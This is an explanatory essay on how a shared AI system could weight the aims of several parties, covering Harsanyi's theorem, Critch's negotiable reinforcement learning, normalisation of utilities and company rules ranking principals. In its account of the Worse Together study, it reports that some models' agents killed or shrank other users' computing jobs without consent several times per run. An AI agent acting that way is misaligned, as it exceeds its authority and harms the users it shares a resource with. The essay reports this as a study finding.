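# How to Weight the Parties When One AI System Serves Several: By Power, Equally or in Proportion

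## Combining several parties' aims in one AI system

AI systems increasingly act for several people or organisations at once. A household may share a robot, a laboratory an agent that schedules computing jobs, and a very large public a chatbot. These people often want different things, so whoever builds or governs the system has to decide, openly or by default, how much each one's aims count. Two older fields are relevant to that decision. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and bargaining theory studies the terms that parties reach when each could walk away. This work has produced four main answers. The weights can follow power, be equal, or be the coefficients in a weighted sum of the kind that the economist John Harsanyi derived from a few axioms. Alternatively, the system can follow a proportional rule, which gives each group a share of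 the outcome that matches its size.

How plausible each way of weighting the parties looks depends on who shares the system and what they could do without it. One extreme is a system that rivals build together instead of competing. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together, and asks how they could specify how much each nation's principles govern it. Either nation could refuse, but it would lose something by doing so.

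In everyday life, this problem arises when people own an AI system together. Critch gives the example of a couple who buy a domestic robot and then give it conflicting commands. Coworkers who share an office agent are in much the same position. Present products suit them badly because, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, most systems implicitly assume one dominant user whose instructions are the only source of authority.

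Nobody bargains when a company trains a public model on many people's feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Most users never rate anything, and if one dissatisfied person leaves, the rest lose almost nothing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that such techniques typically pool preferences across individuals and overlook how contested the underlying values are.

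### Why parties combine

Parties who are free to refuse will share a system only if they expect to do better with it than with one system each. Critch concludes that unless joint ownership is attractive enough to every side, the question of whose values the joint system ought to serve is moot, because the system will never exist. The two nations would each rush to build their own, with less time to check that it is safe, and the couple would end up with two robots working against each other. Parties also tend to give up on sharing a system when they find the negotiation too complicated.

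Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, however, that when a system has little effect on anyone but its owner, parties with separate systems lose only the gains of cooperation. Disagreement becomes dangerous when one party's system can seriously harm another, or when a few operators can benefit by making everyone else worse off. The case for combining is therefore much stronger for two military powers than for two people who want different writing assistants.

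Experiments can partly show how much is lost when each party has a separate system. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured this loss with up to five frontier models in 77 simulated scenarios in which several users drew on one scarce resource. Researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers shared a queue for merging code before a release deadline, urgent patients competed for places at a fully booked clinic, and friends or travellers shared a group order or a booking. In each scenario, the study compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents could exchange messages in only some of the teams. Most scenarios ran 20 times under each arrangement.

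The coordinator produced the better group outcome in all four settings. The figures below are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the teams are those that could exchange messages.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as % of the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
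| Merge queue: value of merged changes, as % of the best feasible plan | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic: % of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did. Teams without a message channel did far worse on the computing budget, reaching 7% and 2% of the best possible value. They did better in the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes.

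Several failures contributed to these numbers. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some models' agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, though Opus 5's agents never did. In the group bookings, the asking user's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it by the time it committed in only 47–67% of runs.

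Better procedures closed much of the gap and sometimes reversed it. When the experimenters told clinic agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on what they heard from other callers and to book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team rose to 95.3%, well above its coordinator. The merge queue results bear more directly on the question of weights. The teams there had mostly ignored the relative value of the changes, but they reached 97% when given the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent that cut the last change from the list. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order alone. In that setting, at least, much of the separate agents' disadvantage came from lacking an agreed ranking of whose work mattered, which they could be given without a single machine acting for all of them.

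Rival parties are a harder case than these users. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that compete mildly and leave room for useful compromises, and none of the simulated users could refuse to take part. The scores also measure how the group did as a whole. In the computing setting, the experimenters added up the value of finished jobs, weighted by each user's priority, so a higher score means a better result under weights the experimenters chose. A researcher whose job ranks last could well prefer a private agent to a coordinator that drops the job for the group's benefit. The study is good evidence that uncoordinated agents waste a shared resource, but whether each party gains by joining depends on how the coordinator divides what it saves.

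### North, South and Isle

In a simple hypothetical case, three regions, North, South and Isle, share an AI system that has 100 units of effort to divide among their projects. Each region has one project, which everyone there wants to advance, and nobody cares about the other regions' projects.

| Region | Share of the people | Share of the power |
|---|---|---|
| North | 60% | 25% |
| South | 30% | 70% |
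| Isle | 10% | 5% |

Each region here is a *party*, meaning a person, group, company, state or AI system whose aims the builders intend the shared system to serve. Each is also a *constituency*, a group of people who want the same thing from the system. Parties and constituencies can differ. For example, speakers of a minority language who use a public chatbot are a constituency, but they have no negotiator and may not know of one another.

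*Utility* is a number for how well an outcome serves a party. In the example, a party's utility equals the effort its own project receives, so if North's project gets 40 units, North's utility is 40. Different parties' utilities have no built-in common unit. The example measures all three projects in units of effort to keep the arithmetic simple, but one more unit may not do as much good for Isle as it would for North.

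A party's *outside option*, also called the disagreement point, is what it can expect if the parties reach no agreement. *Power* is a party's ability to secure what it wants without the others' agreement, and its outside option reflects this ability. For example, South might own most of the data centres and be able to run a respectable system alone, while Isle could run almost nothing. The percentages in the table show the regions' power relative to one another, but working out how many units each region would obtain on its own takes a further assumption.

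An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no change could improve it for one party without making another worse off. A division that leaves ten units idle fails this test, because someone could have them without anyone else getting less. Every division that uses all 100 units passes, even one that gives Isle everything, so Pareto optimality rules out waste but doesn't determine who should get what.

What remains to be chosen is a set of *weights*. A weight is the number by which a party's utility is multiplied (or, in some rules, the power to which it is raised) before the utilities are combined. Critch proves a result that ties weights closely to efficiency. Suppose the machine can choose at random between policies, and call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both of two parties. Then a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises

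w₁ × (party 1's expected utility) + w₂ × (party 2's expected utility)

for some weights that are not negative and add up to one, with each expectation taken under that party's own beliefs. The result extends to any number of parties. Two negotiators who agree only to avoid waste have therefore agreed to act as if some weights were right, and have yet to say which.

### Who counts, on what scale, with what weight, by what rule

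People who ask how much each party should count often treat four separate choices as one. This matters because someone who gets their way on one choice can lose what they gained on another.

Before the parties can be weighted, someone has to decide who counts as one. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling a system aligned says little unless one adds for whom, and distinguishes the companies and developers who hold a stake in a system from the people it merely affects. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, the communities most affected have the least access to correcting the model. Similarly, if a fourth region lay downstream of South's project and had no part in the decision, no choice of weights for North, South and Isle would protect it. For a public model, the choice of raters determines who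 counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a company collecting judgements of harmfulness might select the people most directly affected by the harm, partly because they tend to know more about it.

The effect of a party's weight also depends on the scale of its utility. If South starts to report its utility in tenths of a unit, 40 units of effort score 400, and South has ten times its former influence on a weighted sum although nothing else has changed. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the scales are fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that any comparison of utility between people needs a moral justification that the mathematics of utility cannot supply.

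The number could also measure any of several things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between what is good for a person's own welfare, what that person judges best all things considered, and the answer that a particular survey or training procedure elicits. They imagine a company that asks users whether they would enjoy a model able to generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Averaging those answers may estimate immediate enjoyment fairly well but be a poor way to find out whether the same people think the company should offer such a model.

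The weights have a clear meaning only once the parties and the scale are settled. For the three regions, equal weight per region gives a third each, equal weight per person gives 60, 30 and 10 percent, and weight by power gives 25, 70 and 5 percent. All three weightings have defenders, and the first two are both called equal.

Finally, the parties need a rule that turns weights and utilities into a decision. The numbers 60, 30 and 10 could be multipliers in a sum, chances in a lottery, or shares of the 100 units, and a region that would accept them in one role might reject them in another. Bargaining rules, such as the one the mathematician John Nash proposed, multiply the parties' gains over their outside options instead of adding utilities. Some rules barely use weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a veto for copyright holders and a procedure that defers entirely to whoever objects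 most strongly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that combining preferences is the right goal. They would have each system's stakeholders negotiate standards for it, arguing that people can agree on norms far more easily than on a single measure of everyone's good. This is plausible for rules such as a ban on abusive language. It helps less when a system must divide a fixed budget among projects, because any standard precise enough to guide the system will favour some projects over others, and some negotiators will still have had more say than others in writing it.

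### Priority by role

AI companies already publish rules for what a model should do when the people it serves disagree. OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec, which it calls its public description of how it wants its models to behave, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets boundaries, developers (the businesses that build products on the model) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the changes from the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

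The ranking applies to instructions more than to people. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that each policy in the document and each instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. No user or developer can override the boundary against helping with a bomb. A user who asks for a mocking "roast" generally gets one, because the policy against abuse is a default that ranks below the user's request. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models likewise names several "principals": the company, the operators who build on its models, and the end users.

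Such a ranking determines whose command prevails, but it assigns no weights to the parties' values. If South and Isle are both users and ask for 80 units each, they rank equally, and the ranking does not determine how to split the 100. A tie-break such as "follow the latest instruction" would settle the split, but the result would depend on who spoke last. The ranking also does not account for how much is at stake. When a developer's valid instruction conflicts with a user's, the developer's prevails whether the user stands to lose a little or a lot, unless some higher rule overrides it. OpenAI describes the aim of the arrangement as the most user freedom and developer control that safety allows, which is a reason for dividing control in a certain way but does not provide a measure of the parties' interests.

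The boundaries and defaults that OpenAI writes, and the feedback a company uses to train a model to apply them, favour some people's values over others' before any user gives an instruction. Whoever drafts those rules has to weigh the values of people who disagree, and the order of command among company, developer and user includes no method for doing so.

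## The weighted sum and what fixes its weights

The usual argument for adding up people's aims rests on a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi proved that if a group meets a few conditions of rationality and respects its members' unanimous preferences, it must rank its options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A builder who accepts these conditions for a shared AI system must therefore use a weighted sum, but still has to choose the weights, because the conditions do not determine them.

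### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns *prospects*, options that can lead to different outcomes, each with some probability. It has four premises. First, each party ranks prospects by expected utility, which is the average utility of a prospect's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Second, the group, or the machine that acts for it, also ranks prospects by an expected utility of its own. Third, if every party finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some party also strictly prefers it, the group does too. Fourth, everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. Statements of the theorem often leave this last premise implicit, as Critch remarked in a 2020 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research.

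The utility numbers come from choices between gambles. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) describe someone who likes bananas best and coconuts least, and set the utility of a banana at 1 and of a coconut at 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, a strawberry has a utility of 0.7.

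From the four premises it follows that

group's utility = w₁ × (party 1's utility) + … + wₙ × (party n's utility)

for some weights w₁ to wₙ. Mongin (1994) includes an added constant, which makes no difference to the ranking.

With two parties, we can see why by plotting each prospect as a point, with North's expected utility on the horizontal axis and South's on the vertical axis. Two prospects at the same point are equally good for each region, so the group must rank them equally, and its ranking depends only on where a point lies. A coin toss between two prospects lies halfway along the line between their points, and a group that maximises expected utility values the toss at the average of the two. If the group is indifferent between two prospects, it is therefore indifferent between all the points on the line that joins them, so prospects of equal value form straight lines. These lines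 are also parallel, because mixing every point on one line with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, shifts and shrinks the line without turning it. Straight, parallel, evenly spaced lines are the contours of a weighted sum, and the ratio of the two weights sets their slope.

The group's best option is the point where a contour, moved outwards as far as possible, still touches the set of attainable points. The same drawing explains Critch's result that every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. A machine that can choose at random between two policies can reach every point on the line between them, so the attainable set is convex. A straight line can then touch the set at any point on its outer edge, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

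Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach the theorem by a different route, which makes it easier to see what the premises rule out. In their example, Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and both hate coconuts. With one coin toss, heads gives both the fruit they want and tails gives both a coconut. With another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each has an even chance of getting the fruit they want under either toss, so neither minds which one the group uses, and the group must be indifferent too. It follows that the value of pleasing both is the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. Anyone who prefers the first toss because it leaves Ann and Bob equally well off has to reject a premise, most likely the one about unanimity.

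In this argument, the weights are judgements the group has already made. Ann's weight is the value the group places on Ann getting the best fruit and Bob the worst, on a scale from 0 (both get the worst) to 1 (both get the best). A group that sets this value at 0.9, and the value of the reverse case at 0.1, satisfies every premise. Harsanyi's original version even permitted negative weights, because it required only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. To get equal weights, Harsanyi needed a further argument, about an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone.

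### All 100 units to one region

For North, South and Isle, the weighted sum is highest when one region gets everything. Suppose the builders weight the regions by population, at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Giving all 100 units to North scores 0.6 × 100 = 60. Dividing them 60, 30 and 10 scores only 36 + 9 + 1 = 46, because each unit adds 0.6 to the sum if it goes to North, but only 0.3 if it goes to South and 0.1 if it goes to Isle. If the builders weight by power instead, South has the largest weight and gets all 100 units, so Isle gets nothing either way.

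Equal weights per region do not help Isle either, because every division of the 100 units then has the same score, whether Isle gets all of them or none.

The outcome is also very sensitive to small changes in the weights. If people moved until North had 45% of the population and South 46%, all 100 units would pass from North to South. Parties negotiating over weights would have good reason to fight over the last percentage point, and no weights would single out a division such as 60, 30 and 10. Critch notes that, in general, where the edge of the attainable set is flat, weights pick out a whole stretch of it instead of a single point, and suggests altering the parties' utilities very slightly so that the edge curves. Critch also does not expect two nations to agree to a Pareto optimal policy that ignores one of them, so the choice of weights also has to account for outside options.

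### Giving everyone a chance

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group can have good reason to prefer a lottery. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness*, illustrates the point with one kidney and two patients whose claims to it are equally strong. The group could toss a coin for the kidney or give it to the first patient. Under the theorem's premises, the group must be indifferent, because a mixture of two equally good outcomes is no better than either. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second patient a "fair shake". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk classify his view as a denial of Independence, the axiom of expected utility theory under which mixing two prospects with the same third one never changes which is better.

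Harsanyi saw no reason to exempt public decisions from the axioms of rational choice. Defenders of the theorem can also accommodate the coin toss by describing the outcomes more fully. If being passed over is worse for a patient than losing a fair draw, the patient's utility should reflect that. The group can then prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility. *Fairness and risk attitudes*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, finds some truth in this reply but points out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do so without contradiction.

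Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that Harsanyi's proof depends on an assumption he did not state at first, roughly that the parties' individual outcomes can occur in any combination. They consider this harmless, because ethical theory can cover situations that are merely logically possible. But the outcome "lost a fair draw" is logically impossible in a situation where nobody held a draw. Some versions of the theorem do without the assumption, but they no longer yield unique weights. The reply therefore defends the coin toss by making either the proof or the weights less secure.

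Diamond's objection is more serious for Isle than for the kidney patients, because the weighted sum permits a lottery when claims are equal but rules one out when the weights are unequal. A draw that gave North, South and Isle 60, 30 and 10 percent chances of winning all 100 units would score 46 on population weights, while giving everything to North would score 60. Builders who want Isle to have a chance must either give up expected utility as a standard for the group or count the chance itself as something Isle values.

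### Whether the sum measures welfare

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorems but doubted that they had much to do with utilitarianism, and he criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount. The economist John Weymark later developed the criticism. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, but the numbers in Harsanyi's sum come from people's choices between gambles, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that these numbers rise in step with well-being.

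Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people could have five units of well-being each, or one could have ten and the other none. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but the sum of utilities is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second. A group that maximises this sum gives priority to people who are worse off, which utilitarians do not do. They argue that the theorem does show that a group cautious about gambles with one person's well-being must be equally averse to inequality between people.

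Harsanyi replied that if Sen agreed society should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare was an elaborate "camouflage operation". Greaves offers a better defence of Harsanyi's position. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was going better than another, but "twice as much well-being" had no settled meaning. Greaves compares this to calling one box twice the size of another, which could refer to its volume or to the length of its sides. If that is right, Harsanyi was free to choose a definition based on gambles, and Sen could not point to another definite quantity that it failed to measure.

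The dispute matters to a builder because it affects how much each region gets. Suppose each region is indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. The square root of the number of units is then a suitable measure of a region's utility, since √25 is half of √100. With this measure, the weighted sum is highest when each region's share is proportional to the square of its weight.

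| Weights | Utility | North | South | Isle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | Number of units | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| By population | Square root of units | 78 | 20 | 2 |
| By power | Number of units | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| By power | Square root of units | 11 | 88 | Less than 1 |

The regions' attitudes to risk have changed an all-or-nothing outcome into a division. If 100 units really do four times as much good as 25, this division gives up some weighted welfare to spread the effort more widely, and it would be wrong to say that the machine maximises welfare. If the good done also follows the square root, the division gives up no weighted welfare.

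Some builders may want to add a separate term for equality. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what an AI acting for humanity should maximise, argues against this. It says that intuitions about distributing good things are a poor guide to distributing utility, and that the axioms deserve more trust when they conflict with those intuitions. This is a fair warning against counting the same concern twice, since the square root already allows for each extra unit being worth less. But it doesn't answer Isle's complaint. Isle gets two units or fewer because its weight is small, and neither the axioms nor the square root justifies that weight.

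### When the parties disagree about the facts

Rival states, and even couples, often disagree about what will happen. Critch worked out what a Pareto optimal machine does in that case, assuming that each party knows the other's beliefs and neither wants to revise its own any further.

Start from the sum that such a machine maximises, with each party's expected utility calculated from that party's own probabilities. The machine will observe something before it acts. Each party's expected utility is therefore an average over the possible observations, weighted by the probability the party gives to each. If the terms of the sum are grouped by observation, each possible observation contributes

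w₁ × P₁(observation) × (utility party 1 expects after it) + w₂ × P₂(observation) × (utility party 2 expects after it)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two parties gave to that observation in advance. The machine can choose its response to each observation separately, so it maximises the whole sum by maximising each of these contributions. Once it has observed something, it acts as if each party's weight were the starting weight multiplied by the probability which that party gave to the observation. Each later observation multiplies the weights again. When the parties share all their beliefs, the probabilities are equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

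In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the opposite. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the even split.

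Suppose the starting weights are 50/50 and the robot sees red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 90 to 10. The robot then compares its three options.

| Option after seeing red | Score at 50/50 | Score at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 3 |

No fixed weights can reproduce the bet. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot always gives Bob the cake; between one third and two thirds, it splits the cake; and above two thirds, it gives Alice the cake. Critch shows that each of these policies leaves at least one of them expecting no more than 20, and that the choice of how to break ties at the boundaries does not help. A milder disagreement would not justify a bet. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% confident, one observation would move the weights to 60/40 and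 the robot would still split the cake. Both would prefer this, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

The same effect can give Isle its only chance of getting the 100 units. Suppose the weights are again based on population and utility is again measured in units, but Isle thinks there is a 90% chance of a severe storm season while North and South think there is a 10% chance. If the storms come, the weights of 60, 30 and 10 become 6, 3 and 9, and Isle gets everything. If they don't, North gets everything. North and Isle each expect 90 units. South gets nothing either way, because it agrees with North about the weather and has half its weight.

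Small differences in accuracy add up to large differences in weight. Two parties might start with equal weights and forecast a daily event that happens 60% of the time, one always giving it a probability of 60% and the other 50%. If the event happens on 60 of the first 100 days, their weights are then about 88% and 12%. After 500 days at the same rate, the better forecaster's weight is more than 20,000 times the other's.

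### An agent on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that works this way. It moved around a grid based on FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent can slip on ice. Party 1 wanted it to reach squares marked 1 and believed every move would succeed. Party 2 wanted it to reach squares marked 2 and believed each move had a 0.2 chance of failing and landing the agent on a neighbouring square it had not chosen.

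In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for party 2's goal in the top right corner. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it then headed down towards party 1's goal. Party 2 had given such a run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so weights that started equal would have become about 86 for party 1 and 14 for party 2. In the slippery world, the first move failed. Party 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to party 2's goal.

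The experimenters also estimated how much reward the losing party would expect as the arrangement went on. From each position along the route, they ran 100 simulations under that party's own beliefs and averaged the reward. Party 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then dropped sharply, while Party 1's collapsed after a single slip. Desai and colleagues recognise that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, even though it accepted the terms at the start.

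The experiment confirms that the agent settles bets as the mathematics predicts, but the grid is tiny and the experimenters supplied both parties' beliefs and goals. The experiment provides no evidence that people would accept such a machine. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, called the idea conceptually genius but doubted that people would accept it, because they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else. The reviewer also thought that parties might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough.

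### Should better forecasters have more say?

The case for shifting weights is that the parties want them to shift. Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet, so a builder who forbids it makes both worse off by their own estimates. Critch told Filan that this could matter for cooperation, because a plan that leaves possible gains unused may needlessly give one party less than it could get alone, and that party may withdraw.

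It is harder to argue that accurate forecasters deserve more influence over values. Critch points out that the machine's calculation has the same form as uncertainty about which party is right about both facts and values. On that reading, seeing a red cake is evidence that Alice's utility is the correct one to maximise. Critch calls this reading a bit unnatural, and it is hard to see how a cake's colour could bear on who ought to eat it. The shift in influence therefore has to be justified by the parties' consent, which is a weaker justification when a party doesn't understand what they are betting on.

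Critch said in the interview that the result is not a recommendation and that following it could end badly. Critch's example was the recording of the interview. Suppose the guest assumes the recording service respects privacy and the host knows it does not. Both are happy to go ahead, but only because the guest is mistaken. A machine that settles such a bet at every step could keep reducing the less informed party's influence for as long as it runs. Critch presented this as a conflict between cooperation and fairness and had no formula for balancing them.

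Filan suggested that people already accept such institutions, for example the stock market, where traders who know more do better. Critch replied that many people do object to the stock market, partly because it gives more resources to institutions that can afford to predict it well. Filan pointed out that an ordinary investor can buy an index fund and share in the market's growth without special knowledge. Parties to the kind of shared machine Critch describes have no equivalent option, because they can't opt out of the bets and keep their starting weights. Among rival states, the party with the most sensors and analysts will usually forecast best. If that party is also the most powerful, equal starting weights will drift towards weights by power.

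The parties could avoid part of this by sharing what they know before they fix the policy. Critch's mathematics assumes they have already done so, which is unrealistic when one has seen things the other has not. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for the other's information. The less informed party would still lose some weight, but it would know in advance how much.

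### Agreement for opposite reasons

A more basic objection is that Alice and Bob's agreement may not count for much. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring a flood of foreign goods and people. The rest value the old way of life and expect only a little extra traffic. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that an international organisation should not treat it as a reason to pay for the bridge, because a preference alone is no reason to build and the reasons behind these preferences contradict each other. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives an example closer to the case of rival states, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

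The cake bet has the same structure. Alice and Bob disagree about which colour is likely and about who should get the cake, and the two disagreements cancel out, so both prefer the same policy. Each expects 27, but they cannot both be right, because the robot has only one cake, worth 30 to whoever gets all of it. An onlooker who thinks red and green are equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each of them, which is less than the 20 each would get from an even split.

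Mongin also reports an impossibility theorem for individuals who differ in both beliefs and utilities. An observer cannot in general have a single consistent set of beliefs and utilities and also respect every preference the individuals share. Under the weaker form of the unanimity condition, the observer must adopt one individual's beliefs or one individual's utilities, and under the stronger form there is no solution. Critch's machine keeps unanimity but gives up the single set of beliefs, since it evaluates Alice's prospects with Alice's probabilities and Bob's with Bob's. According to Mongin, most writers would rather give up unanimity than the observer's rationality.

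Mongin considers a compromise in which unanimity binds only when people agree about both the probabilities and the utilities. This avoids the impossibility, but even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, replacing it afterwards, and neither sees the other's draw. Both tell an observer that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so the observer should conclude that they drew two, an even number. If the two people hear each other's answers, they will correct themselves. A machine that collected the parties' forecasts separately could repeat their shared mistake, which is another reason to have them exchange information first.

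Some disagreements will remain after the exchange. Builders who follow Mongin then have to choose one set of probabilities for the machine to use for everyone. If they choose even odds for red and green and keep the weights at 50/50, the robot splits the cake. Alice and Bob would both have preferred the bet, so the builders have overruled them by choosing those odds.

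## Equal weight for persons, parties or stakes

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and the most common proposal is to make them equal. People who agree on that may still disagree about what to equalise. The United Nations General Assembly gives every member state one vote, whatever its population, while a national referendum gives every voter one. For other decisions, it seems more appropriate to give equal weight to each unit of *stake*, or how much the decision affects someone, so a person with ten times as much to lose counts ten times as much.

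Suppose that 60 people live in North, 30 in South and 10 in Isle, and that their shared system must go offline for maintenance either early or late in the day. The early slot would save each northerner one hour of waiting a month. The late slot would save each southerner half an hour a month and each islander six hours.

| Equal weight for each | Early slot | Late slot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
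| Region | 1 | 2 | Late |
| Person | 60 | 40 | Early |
| Hour saved | 60 | 75 | Late |

If the late slot saved each islander only two hours, it would save 35 hours in all, and counting hours would also favour the early slot. The regions would still choose the late slot by two to one.

Counting parties equally suits states that recognise each other as equals, but here it gives each islander six times the say of a northerner, and it rewards any party that can split itself in two. Counting people equally avoids both problems but ignores how much each person has at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of one person who finds a mask inconvenient and another who will fall severely ill unless the first wears it. The second person's preference should count for more. Weighting by stakes handles such cases if there is a unit for measuring the stakes. Hours work well enough for waiting times,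 but most conflicts have no such unit.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

Equal weights don't determine a decision until the parties' gains and losses are measured on the same scale. If the northerners reported their savings in minutes and everyone else used hours, the early slot would win by 3,600 to 75. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) explains that two people's utilities alone give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea is twice as large for Alice as the gap between beer and vodka is for Bob.

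The simplest remedy is to scale by *range*, so that each party's worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. When there are only two options, each party gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other, so adding up the scores is the same as counting votes. The early slot wins by 60 to 40, and an islander's six hours count the same as a southerner's half-hour.

Builders can let some decisions matter more to some parties by setting the scale once, across all the decisions the system may face. An islander who cares little about most of them will then have more influence over the maintenance slot. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer this broad version, partly because a scale that changes with each decision can produce cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. They admit that the broad version is much harder to use. Builders would need to know how each option compares with everything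 else the system might do.

Range scaling also ignores the utilities between the extremes. Suppose North and South must choose one of ten plans. North finds five acceptable and five unacceptable, and sees no other difference between them. South has one favourite and one plan it dreads, and has no strong feelings about the other eight. The alternative is to scale by *variance*, the average squared distance of a party's utilities from their mean. This means dividing each party's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is 0.5 for North and about 0.24 for South.

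| Plans | North's utility | South's utility | Sum, scaled by range | Sum, scaled by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South's favourite | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.15 |
| Four that South finds fairly good | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.49 |
| Four that South finds fairly poor | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.66 |
| The plan South dreads | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |

Range scaling selects a plan that North accepts, while variance scaling selects South's favourite. Range scaling favours parties who sort everything into good and bad, because nearly every disagreement spans the whole scale for them. Variance scaling reduces that advantage and helps parties who care intensely about a few outcomes.

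Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord developed these scales mainly for a person who faces the same problem when unsure which moral theory is right. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. Under range scaling, a lie is as bad on the second theory as those ten billion lives are on the first. Sophie must therefore not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family, and this would hold even if she had far less confidence in the second theory.

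Their case for variance starts with a party that is indifferent between all options and so has no influence when utilities are summed. The further a party's utilities are from indifference, the more say it has. If the builders measure this as ordinary geometric distance, with each option as a dimension, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving the parties equal variance gives them equal say. Other measures of distance lead to range scaling or to a scale based on average deviation from the median. A second argument, based on how much a little extra weight would be worth to each party, also supports variance under the assumptions they find most natural. They call their conclusion tentative.

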